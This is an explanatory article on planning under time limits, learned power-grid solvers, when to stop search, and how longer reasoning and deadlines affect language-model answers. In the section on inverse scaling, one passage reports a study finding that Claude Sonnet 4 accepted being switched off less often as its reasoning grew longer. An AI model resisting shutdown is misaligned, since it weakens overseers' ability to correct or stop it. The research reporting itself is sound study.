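The difference between the two numbers also limits how much further planning can help. The ambulance program can shorten its 13-minute route by at most four minutes, so holding the ambulance back for longer than that can't make it arrive sooner.

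A plan can be good even when the gap is large. If the road between A and C were closed, the 13-minute route would be optimal, but the program would still report a bound of 1.44 until it explored A. Solvers can also find the best plan early and then spend most of their time proving that nothing better exists.

### Fast answers that break physical limits

Weighted A* may return a slow route, but every stretch of it is a road on the map. By contrast, a plan that breaks a constraint may be impossible or dangerous to carry out.

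Electricity dispatch shows the difference. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem to find how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading lines or pushing voltages outside their limits. The full alternating-current version is NP-hard, and conventional solvers must solve it again whenever demand changes, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the answer directly.

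*Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports a learned method that ran 780 and 1,121 times as fast as the conventional solver IPOPT on its two largest local networks. The largest cost gap was 0.25%, but this was measured on test cases and, unlike an ARA* bound, does not guarantee how large the gap will be on a new case.

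A plan can also come close to the optimal cost while breaking the grid's limits. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 learned methods on standard test grids. On a simplified model of a grid with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but violated network limits. Using the wrong generators may barely change the total cost, but it changes the flows on individual lines. Another method averaged 24.5% below the optimal cost on a 30-bus grid. No plan that respects the limits can cost less than the optimum, so the apparent savings came from breaking them.

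Penalizing violations during training reduces them, but *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) found that penalties could not rule them out. Many systems therefore add a repair step. In *UNION*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one network on seven grids, including South Korea's 4,492-bus transmission grid. Their repair step adjusts the generator settings, recalculates the state of the grid and keeps the adjustment only if it removes the violations or reduces them enough. Otherwise it halves the adjustment and tries again.

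Before repair, an average of 99.73% of the individual constraints held, but only 27.24% of the answers satisfied all of them. A large grid has so many constraints that even a small failure rate leaves most answers violating at least one. If 99.7% of 10,000 constraints hold, 30 are still violated. After repair, 99.56% of the answers satisfied every constraint, and the average cost gap rose only from 1.20% to 1.23%.

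Repair also takes time, especially if it calls a conventional solver, as the method in the two lower rows does.

| Test | Answers within limits before repair | Time without repair | Result after repair | Time with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, three largest grids | 0% to 46%, depending on the grid | 55–58 ms | All within limits | 108–114 ms |
| Liu and colleagues, 118 buses | None passed the check | 11 ms | Violations close to zero | 564 ms |
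| Liu and colleagues, 300 buses | None passed the check | 18 ms | Repair failed on 10.8% | 1,553 ms |

The teams used different methods and hardware, so the times are comparable only within a row. In Liu and colleagues' tests, repair made the process about 50 times slower on the smaller grid and 87 times slower on the larger one. A speed-up measured before repair can be very misleading.

Repair may also fail when the grid is under strain, which is when operators most need a good answer. When Park and colleagues removed single generators from a 118-bus grid, only about 70% of the repaired answers met every limit. On hourly snapshots of the Korean grid over five days, the figure was 72.9%, or 82.8% with further training during that period. When Liu and colleagues tested a heavily loaded 118-bus grid with changed operating limits, the prediction error of their top-ranked alternating-current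 method rose from 0.3% to 87%. Only the two methods that enforced the new limits by further optimization kept violations low.

### Stopping without a useful bound

A valid bound can be too loose to help anyone decide when to stop. Likhachev and colleagues gave ARA* 90 seconds to plan for a robot arm with 20 joints. It found a path with a cost of 657 and a bound of 14.9, which proves only that no path costs less than about 44. The path might be nearly optimal, or it might cost almost 15 times as much as the best one.

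Many robot planners provide no bound on how much longer their path is than the shortest one. They sample positions at random, join them into a path that avoids obstacles and keep looking for a shorter one. Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, trained programs to decide when such planners should stop. This is hard because paths improve in jumps. A planner may first find a long way around a wall and only much later find a narrow gap through it, so a path that hasn't improved for a while may still improve.

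The experiments covered three planners and five types of simulated environment, with 4,500 recorded runs for training and 500 for testing. The score for each run was

a × path quality − (1 − a) × time used

with quality and time both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares a recurrent neural network, which reads the run's history, with two simple rules that stop at a fixed time or a fixed quality. The "best possible" column shows the score from choosing every stopping time in hindsight.

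| Planner | Weight on quality (*a*) | Best possible | Learned network | Fixed time | Fixed quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRT* | 0.8 | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.575 | 0.634 |
| RRT* | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.072 | −0.283 |
| Lazy PRM* | 0.8 | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.559 | 0.588 |
| Lazy PRM* | 0.2 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.367 |

When quality mattered most, the network was clearly worth using with RRT*, but a fixed quality target did just as well with Lazy PRM*. When time mattered most, a fixed time limit did about as well as the network with both planners, and it beat another learned method, which scored only 0.031 with RRT*.

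To measure quality during a run, the program also had to estimate the length of the shortest possible path. Sung and colleagues tested three ways to do this with RRT*. In one environment, the average score was 0.63 with the true length, 0.58 with a neural network's prediction from a map and 0.39 with the straight-line distance. The straight-line distance is a valid lower bound, but it was about 26% shorter than the true shortest path. The neural network's prediction led to much better stopping decisions, although it came with no guarantee.

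### A tight bound on the wrong objective

A bound of 1 proves that a plan is optimal for the stated objective, but that objective may leave out something important. The outdoor robot of Likhachev and colleagues also had a fast planner that considered only position. Its optimal route made sharp 45-degree turns, and the robot would have had to stop completely at each one. The first ARA* plan had a weaker bound of 2.5 but was much better for the robot because its objective accounted for speed and direction. More computing would not have improved the position-only route, which was already optimal for its objective.

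### When no first plan is ready

Until a program has a first plan, it has nothing to carry out and no cost to compare with a lower bound. ARA* explores each state at most once in its first search, which limits how long that search can take, but that limit is very high for the 20-joint arm, which has more than 10²⁶ states. The experiments on learned stopping avoid this problem by measuring time only from when the first path appears.

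Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) studied the period before that in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*. A robot has several outline plans, such as different sequences of rooms to drive through, and must work out the detailed movements for one of them. It must finish both planning and moving by the deadline, but knows only the probabilities of how long each will take. The aim is to finish on time, with no reward for a better plan.

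In the worked example, the deadline is five time steps away, and every action takes either one step or ten to carry out, with equal probability. Plan 3 has a single action that always takes three steps to plan, so a program that chooses this plan immediately succeeds half the time. Plans 1 and 2 start with the same action, which takes either one or four steps to plan, with equal probability. Each then has a different second action that takes one step to plan.

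The best policy spends one step planning the shared action. This has a 25% chance of producing a movement that takes one step. In that case, the robot has time to try both second actions if necessary, and succeeds 75% of the time. Otherwise, it has time to switch to plan 3, which has a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of success is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 56.25%.

Finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, so Sung and colleagues used an approximation that picks the plan most likely to succeed if given all the remaining time, works on it for one step, and then chooses again. In 100 simulated runs per task, it succeeded 48% of the time in a navigation task and 53% in an object-moving task. Always choosing the plan with the shortest average total time succeeded in 43% and 48% of runs, and taking turns among the plans never succeeded. A more thorough search for the best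 allocation succeeded in only 25% and 15% of runs, even with an average of 21 and 45 seconds of computing.

The margin over the shortest-average rule is smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points on each figure. The difference was much clearer, with success rates of 67% and 34%, in a small artificial problem where some plans had a good average time but a substantial risk of running very late. In the two robot tasks, even the best method missed the deadline in about half of the runs, so a robot that relied on it would often need a fallback.

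## Does more reasoning give a language model better answers?

With no deadline, more reasoning usually helps a language model on problems it can solve only some of the time. It makes little difference on problems that are very easy or far too hard, and on some tasks it makes the answers worse. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace takes the place of a planner's search. ARA* keeps its best plan and can report a bound on that plan's cost, but a language model has no such bound and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

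### Longer traces and parallel attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so doubling the length of a trace roughly doubles the time it takes to write. At 100 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens take 50 seconds.

Users can control the length of a model's reasoning with an effort setting, such as "low", "medium" or "high", or with a hard budget, a maximum number of tokens. When a model reaches a hard budget, the software may cut it off with no answer, or end the reasoning and ask for an answer immediately. Many responses finish before reaching the budget. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, and those on the medium setting wrote only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed.

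A system can also attempt the same question several times. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between extending one trace, combining several finished answers, and searching over unfinished answers, dropping weak ones early. Within a single trace, the model can recover from an early mistake only if it revises its own work. Separate attempts may start differently, and the system can then choose the most common final answer.

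Running several attempts in parallel takes as much computing as running them in sequence, but the wait is shorter. Suppose five attempts take 3,000, 4,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, running them one after another takes 250 seconds. With enough hardware to run them all at once, the wait is 90 seconds, which is how long the longest attempt takes. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes stopping once the first few attempts have finished and voting among those. If the vote uses the first three, the wait falls to 40 seconds.

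Taking the most common answer from several attempts helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If each of five independent attempts has a 60% chance of being right, the vote is right at least 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance and the wrong attempts all agree, the vote is right only 32% of the time.

### Where the returns flatten

Early research reported large gains. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that longer reasoning could improve results more than a larger model would. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that a smaller model can sometimes outperform a much larger one when both have a well-chosen amount of computing.

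Raising a model's token limit helps when the old limit was cutting answers off. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and harmed one. The model used only 2.9 more tokens on average in that experiment, so the higher limit hardly changed what it did.

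The point at which accuracy levels off depends on the task. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy was already flat at 256 tokens on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). On the harder AIME exam, accuracy never settled, because some attempts failed to converge on an answer at any budget. *CurveBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell from a picture which closed curves lie inside which others. When Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking's token budget doubled from 8,192 to 16,384, its share of fully correct answers rose from 2.8% to 21.7% on the easier pictures, but only from 4.6% to 7.9% on the harder ones.

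McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their budgets count everything a model reads and writes, including its use of tools and repeated submissions. The gain in the table is the average improvement from the usual budget, or from the top of the usual range, to the largest budget tested. The last two columns compare one long run with ten runs that share the same total budget.

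| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
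| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On HealthBench, all six models leveled off within 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at the token limit. The institute tested ten models on 71 cybersecurity challenges with up to 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the limit.

These scores are higher than a user would usually get. A run counts as a success if any of its submissions is right, so the curve can't fall when a model abandons a right answer. In half of the runs, the model saw the score of each submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

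The figures for ten runs also count a question as solved if any run solves it. They don't come from a vote, so a user would need a reliable checker to pick out the right answer. Splitting the budget helps only if each run still gets enough tokens. Ten runs overtook one at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long run, although the test had only 12 problems.

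*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found diminishing returns from higher effort settings in every model family it examined that offers several settings. Maximum effort even lowered accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the traces of six models averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens without a tight limit, and the models with shorter traces generally lost less accuracy under one.

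Averages over a whole benchmark can hide where extra reasoning matters. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solved them. The length of the reasoning trace mattered mainly on questions the model solved in some attempts but not others. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at nearly every length. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning did not reliably improve answers to questions that depend on knowing facts.

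### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and varied the length of reasoning in two ways:

- In the controlled setup, the prompt asked for a certain amount of reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" and a number of tokens. For OpenAI's models, the team used the built-in effort settings. It then compared average accuracy across the requested amounts.
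- In the natural setup, the prompt did not mention a budget. The team collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the shortest answers to all questions with the second shortest, and so on.

The simplest tasks mention two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then add irrelevant probability statements or Python code before asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. A third task asks the model to predict students' grades from their habits, and a fourth uses logic puzzles in which clues determine who has which property. The table gives the results for three of the models as reasoning grew longer.

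| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Roughly stable | Fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup with five distractions |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in the controlled setup | Improved in the controlled setup | No clear change |
| Predicting grades without examples | Worse in the controlled setup | No clear trend | Partly worse in the controlled setup |
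| Logic puzzles | Worse in the natural setup, uneven in the controlled one | Worse in the natural setup, no clear trend overall in the controlled one | Worse in both setups |

Gema and colleagues read the traces to find out why. In the counting tasks, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. Familiar wording also misled them. One question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognized the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics instead of answering "1". OpenAI o3 did better when more distractions made the paradox harder to recognize.

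In the grades task, study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades in the prompt largely corrected this. In the logic puzzles, the shortest traces tended to work through the clues systematically, while the longest tested many possibilities and rechecked deductions that were already sound.

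The team also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on the standard arithmetic benchmarks MultiArith, ASDiv and GSM8K. It also stayed high on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant information to school word problems, so distraction alone is not enough to cause the harm. Most of the tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy were artificial, and the nine models all date from 2025, so the drops could be much smaller or larger in current models doing ordinary work.

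A reader commenting on *inverse scaling in test time compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the paper, also objected that confusion could cause a model both to write more and to get the answer wrong. This is a serious problem for the natural setup. Comparing five answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but one of the five attempts may still have gone wrong early. The objection is weaker for the controlled setup, which compares averages by the amount of reasoning requested, not the actual length of each trace. Claude Opus 4's drop on the counting tasks appeared there too. But asking for more reasoning also changes the prompt, and a model might take the request as a sign that the question is hard.

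Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar pattern with other models and tasks. They added irrelevant documents, old conversations or misleading passages to 11 datasets, and accuracy fell as traces grew longer. They compared traces whose length varied naturally, so the confusion objection applies here too.

### Is a longer trace more reliable?

Answers with longer reasoning traces are usually less reliable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that correct traces were shorter on average than incorrect ones in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In all three models, accuracy first rose with trace length and then fell. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports the same pattern across repeated answers to a single question, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as a consistent finding.

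Part of the explanation is that harder questions lead to longer traces. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right with 1,000 tokens each and 50% of hard ones right with 10,000. Its long traces are much less accurate than its short ones, but limiting it to 1,000 tokens on the hard questions might lower its accuracy on them to 10%. *Don't Overthink it* separates the effect of length from that of difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. Harder questions did need more reasoning, but shorter attempts at a given question were more often right. Even this comparison does not prove that the extra length caused the errors, because an attempt that goes wrong early may then run longer.

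*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) measures what happens to an answer as its own trace continues. Many accuracy curves average only the traces still running, so they can fall even when no answer has become worse. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, one of the remaining two is right, so accuracy falls from 75% to 50% without any answer changing.

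To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues requested an answer every 512 tokens without disturbing the original trace. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but those that finished were more often right, and their removal from the group lowered the average by 16.8 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the traces that kept running gained 20.0 points, but the removal of finished traces lowered the average by 24.4, for a net fall of 4.4. Both effects appeared in all six models tested, although the gain was within the margin of error in the one run with a budget of 16,384 tokens.

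They also took 379 moments at which the smaller model had a right answer and continued each trace four times. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, so longer reasoning does sometimes lose a right answer. But in 348 cases all four continuations kept it, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. The results explain many of the declining curves on standard benchmarks. They don't contradict the drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting tasks, because these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and worked on mathematics without planted distractions.

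Long reasoning can be a useful warning of error, even if length does not cause most errors. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that models also reported lower confidence after longer traces. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that errors varied more from attempt to attempt on questions that drew longer reasoning. A vote among several attempts could help on such questions, because scattered wrong answers are less likely to outnumber the right one.

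### Letting a model stop itself

Early-exit methods end a model's reasoning when its current answer seems good enough. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes several that rely on the model's confidence. One has the model write a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, then averages the probabilities the model gave to that answer's tokens. If the average is above a set threshold, the model stops reasoning. Another uses a probe, a small network that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its current answer is correct.

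Zhou and colleagues apply the value of computation to a reasoning trace. On this approach, the model should continue only if doing so would raise its chance of being right by enough to justify the extra tokens. Estimating that gain requires a forecast for both the current answer and the final one. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now raises expected accuracy in the first trace and lowers it in the second. Relying on the current answer alone can also mislead. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into traces that had a right answer, the model was right only 32.2% of the time if it answered immediately, but 93.6% of the time if it continued.

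Papers that introduce early-exit methods often report large savings. With the probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a model used 19% fewer tokens at an unchanged accuracy of 88.6%, or 24% fewer at 88.2%. *LYNX* (2025) also uses a model's internal activity to decide when to stop. The table shows its results alongside those of Zhou and colleagues, who replayed stopping rules on recorded traces. Their "perfect" rule is given the correct answers, so it shows the most any rule could gain. They also tested practical methods, including the agreement rule.

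| Stopping rule | Test | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LYNX | GSM8K | 40–65% | Same or better |
| LYNX | MATH-500 | 35–60% | Up to 12 points higher |
| LYNX | AIME 2024 | More than 50% | Same |
| Perfect rule, 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | 39% | 1.8 points higher |
| Perfect rule, 7-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | 39% | 2.5 points higher |
| Answer agreement, 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | 42% | 11.8 points lower |
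| Answer agreement, 7-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | 49% | 16.2 points lower |

None of the practical stopping rules that Zhou and colleagues replayed both saved tokens and improved accuracy. Since even perfect stopping gained only about 2 points on MATH-500, the 12-point gain for LYNX probably depends on a different model or a weaker baseline. Saving tokens is a better reason to use early exit than improving accuracy.

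A stricter confidence threshold does not necessarily keep a model from stopping too soon. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On olympiad problems, even the stricter thresholds stopped many traces too soon. On GPQA Diamond, the thresholds with fewer failures saved few tokens. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold that stops the model when its confidence stays too low, which saves tokens on questions it is unlikely to solve.

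Developers can also train a model to keep its reasoning within a length limit, for example by rewarding correct answers and deducting points for going over. Prompts alone control length only loosely. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the amount of reasoning they requested and the amount they got.

A system can also save time before reasoning starts, by turning reasoning off for easy questions or routing them to a smaller model. *The Zero-Step Thinking* treats the choice of whether to reason as a harder form of early exit, because there is no partial trace to judge. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of compute per question and a small one uses 1. Sending 70% of questions to the small model cuts the average to 3.7 units. If the small model gets 95% of those questions right and the large one would have got 98%, overall accuracy falls by 2.1 percentage points.

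The system could instead try the small model on every question and send the 30% with the least confident answers to the larger model. This takes 4 units on average and lets the system judge an actual answer, but the hardest questions take longer because they have to go through both models.

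## How do deadlines change the value of a language model's reasoning?

A deadline can cancel most of the benefit of reasoning, because the answers that take longest are often the ones that would have helped most. Barazandeh and colleagues measured this on their simulated laboratory decisions. A sample of optical fiber or quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles) is either good or bad, and a language model receives a few noisy measurements before it must choose what to do. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1 point, and rejecting earns nothing, apart from a tiny deduction for the time it takes to remove the sample. If the model doesn't answer in time, the sample is rejected by default.

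The simulation fixes every probability in advance, so a short program can calculate the best decision exactly. Regret, the expected value of the best action minus that of the chosen one, measures the quality of a model's answer. If a sample has an 80% chance of being good, accepting it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so a model that rejects it has a regret of about 0.6. A laboratory with such a program would not need a language model, and the exact values serve only to show how much the model's reasoning is worth.

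The main tests used Claude Haiku 5.5 in a fast mode, which answers directly, and a thinking mode, which can reason first. Across 1,200 decisions with no deadline, thinking cut the average regret from 0.268 to 0.057. Most of the fast mode's regret came from asking to continue work on samples it should have accepted. There was no time left for further work, but the model had to infer this from the schedule. The tests detected no further gain from higher effort settings. Thinking did not clearly help Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast mode already had a regret of 0.062.

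Barazandeh and colleagues then added deadlines and allowed only two answers, accept or reject. With 60 seconds per decision, Haiku's thinking mode earned 0.123 points more than its fast mode. With 2.1 seconds, it earned only 0.005 more because nearly half of its answers came too late. When the clock started at the measurement instead of the request, at least 96.5% of the answers in each mode missed the 2.1-second deadline. Preparing and spacing out the requests typically took 4.6 seconds, so a faster model would have made almost no difference.

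### Why two averages can mislead

When a fallback replaces late answers, the value of a reasoning mode is the share of answers that arrive on time multiplied by the average gain of those answers over the fallback. A designer who uses the average gain of all answers instead will overestimate the value if late answers gain more than on-time ones. Suppose half of the answers arrive on time, and the on-time answers gain 0.05 on average while the late ones would have gained 0.35. The average gain of all answers is 0.2, so the designer would predict a value of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per decision. The actual value is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction.

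In general, let *t* be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late answers. If every answer is valid, the average gain is t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late. The prediction exceeds the delivered value by

t·(t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late) − t·v_on = t·(1 − t)·(v_late − v_on)

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. The error is zero if all answers are on time, if none are, or if late and on-time answers are equally valuable. It changes sign if the on-time answers are worth more than the late ones.

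To measure the error, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast and one thinking answer for each of 1,200 new decisions and recorded when each answer arrived. They applied a 2.1-second deadline afterwards, so that changing the deadline would not change the answers. About 45% of the thinking answers were on time. These gained an average of 0.051 over rejecting the sample, while the late ones would have gained 0.251 if they had arrived in time. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average gain of all thinking answers predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the system would have received only 0.023.

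Some of that error comes from mixing different kinds of decision. Within groups of similar decisions, the prediction for thinking was 0.047, still about twice the actual result and nearly equal to fast mode's actual 0.048. A designer relying on the prediction would have judged the two modes about equally good.

In thinking mode, 96% of the on-time answers contained no reasoning. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens gained 0.526 on average, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds. The reasoning may not have caused the gain, since the model may reason longer on samples where rejecting is a serious mistake.

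In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more, at 0.206 against 0.066, and the prediction was again too high. The ranking was less stable, and fast mode was no longer ahead. The error also depends on the fallback. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the system accepted every late sample, the prediction understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

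The best choice of model also depends on the deadline. In a comparison of four Claude models with a 2.1-second deadline, Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode delivered the most value, 0.284 per decision. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 0.047, but would have delivered 0.454 if its late answers had counted. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, a more expensive, accelerated version of Opus was best. Standard Opus typically took 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 on hard ones. A third of the decisions in this comparison were hard, compared with 2.5% in an ordinary sample.

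Even so, the faulty prediction rarely led to a bad choice of model, though it was more misleading about how much a model would contribute. Choosing by the prediction and choosing by the delivered value gave different results in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

### Many requests on one server

A model that meets a deadline on a quiet server can miss it on a busy one. Barazandeh and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and sent it bursts of simultaneous requests with a 45-second deadline.

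| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Speed of one thinking answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Average wait for the first token | 2.1 s | 10.0 s |
| Average arrival of a thinking answer | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

By the usual measure of a server, total output, the busy condition was three times as productive. But an answer of *n* tokens, written at *r* tokens per second after a first wait of t₀, meets a deadline *s* only if

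n ≤ r·(s − t₀)

Based on the averages in the table, the limit falls from about 1,500 tokens to about 600. The typical thinking answer on the busy server had about 1,260 tokens. Fast answers had seven tokens each, and all arrived on time at both loads.

The bursts were a harsh test. In an earlier trial, 56 simulated laboratories running together without thinking did not fully load the processor. Real requests would usually be more spread out, although an attacker could produce a burst on purpose.

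### Decisions that stay in force

The laboratory system discards a late answer. Many other programs keep applying the last answer until a newer one replaces it, so an old decision stays in effect while a slow model responds. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a call center that must stop recording while a customer reads out a card number. If the model takes two seconds to respond, the recording contains two seconds of card digits, even if its answer is correct.

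They measure this with in-force accuracy, the share of time during which the decision being applied is the right one. Suppose a session lasts *H* seconds and *K* different decisions are correct in turn. A model that is never wrong but always *L* seconds late loses *L* seconds at the start and at every change. If each decision stays correct for longer than *L*, then

in-force accuracy = 1 − K·L/H

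Suppose a model always decides correctly but takes 2 seconds per decision. In a two-minute call that requires 12 successive decisions, it has the right decision in place 80% of the time. If the same events happen within one minute, that falls to 60%.

At any moment, a model's error can come from judgment, latency or both. In a judgment error, the answer is based on the current situation but is wrong. In a latency error, the answer was right for an earlier situation that has since changed, or no answer has arrived yet. Both causes apply when an outdated answer was already wrong for the situation it was based on. Designers can use this distinction to judge whether a faster model or a more accurate one would help.

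Lin and Wang tested models on eight scripted scenarios covering a programming tool, an assembly station, customer support calls and a presenter controlling slides by voice. They recorded each model's answers and response times with an update every 2 seconds. They then recalculated the results for update intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds and averaged them, giving each doubling of the interval the same weight.

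One of the models, Jev, is a "decision model", which takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each one without writing any text. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev typically responded in about a third of a second and answered 72.6% of a large set of untimed questions correctly, compared with 81.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6 Astra are language models from OpenAI.

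| Model | Typical response | Accuracy ignoring time | Average in-force accuracy | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% | Judgment |
| Terra, no reasoning | 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% | Latency |
| Terra, low effort | 2.1 s | 95.8% | 52.1% | Latency |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 2.4 s | 99.9% | 49.5% | Latency |
| Luna, low effort | 2.4 s | 89.9% | 45.5% | Latency |
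| Luna, no reasoning | 1.3 s | 43.5% | 30.9% | Judgment |

Astra almost never gave a wrong answer, but its answers were out of date 47.4% of the time. Turning off reasoning helped Terra but harmed Luna; only Terra stayed fairly accurate without it.

Jev's lead depends on how quickly the situation changes. With updates every 8 seconds, Astra was right 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%. Astra and both versions of Terra score higher than Jev when the average covers only intervals from 1 to 8 seconds. A designer therefore can't use the single score to choose a model without knowing how often the right decision changes in the application.

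In-force accuracy also weights every second equally, although recording a card number for two seconds may do far more harm than resuming the recording two seconds late. Lin and Wang fixed the events in advance, so a bad decision never changed what happened next. In practice, a wrong instruction at an assembly station could create new problems for the model to solve.

### Slowing and pausing the clock

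A model might fail at a live task because it is slow or because the task is difficult. *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) runs the same games at different speeds to separate these explanations. In one of its 100 small visual games, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a rotating keyboard, and by the time a slow model clicks, the key has moved.

GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning effort, solved 9% of the games at normal speed. It solved 17% when the clock ran at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth, and 75% when the game paused for each decision. Most of its failures at normal speed were therefore due to time pressure.

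The value of extra reasoning grew with the time available. At normal speed, the very high effort setting solved only one more game in a hundred than the low setting. It solved 15 more at a sixty-fourth of normal speed and 17 more with the game paused.

Time was not the main problem for every model. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 1% of the live games and only 2% of matching versions that did not require quick reactions. One of the two human authors solved 9 of 20 randomly chosen live games at first sight, so the games were difficult but far from impossible.

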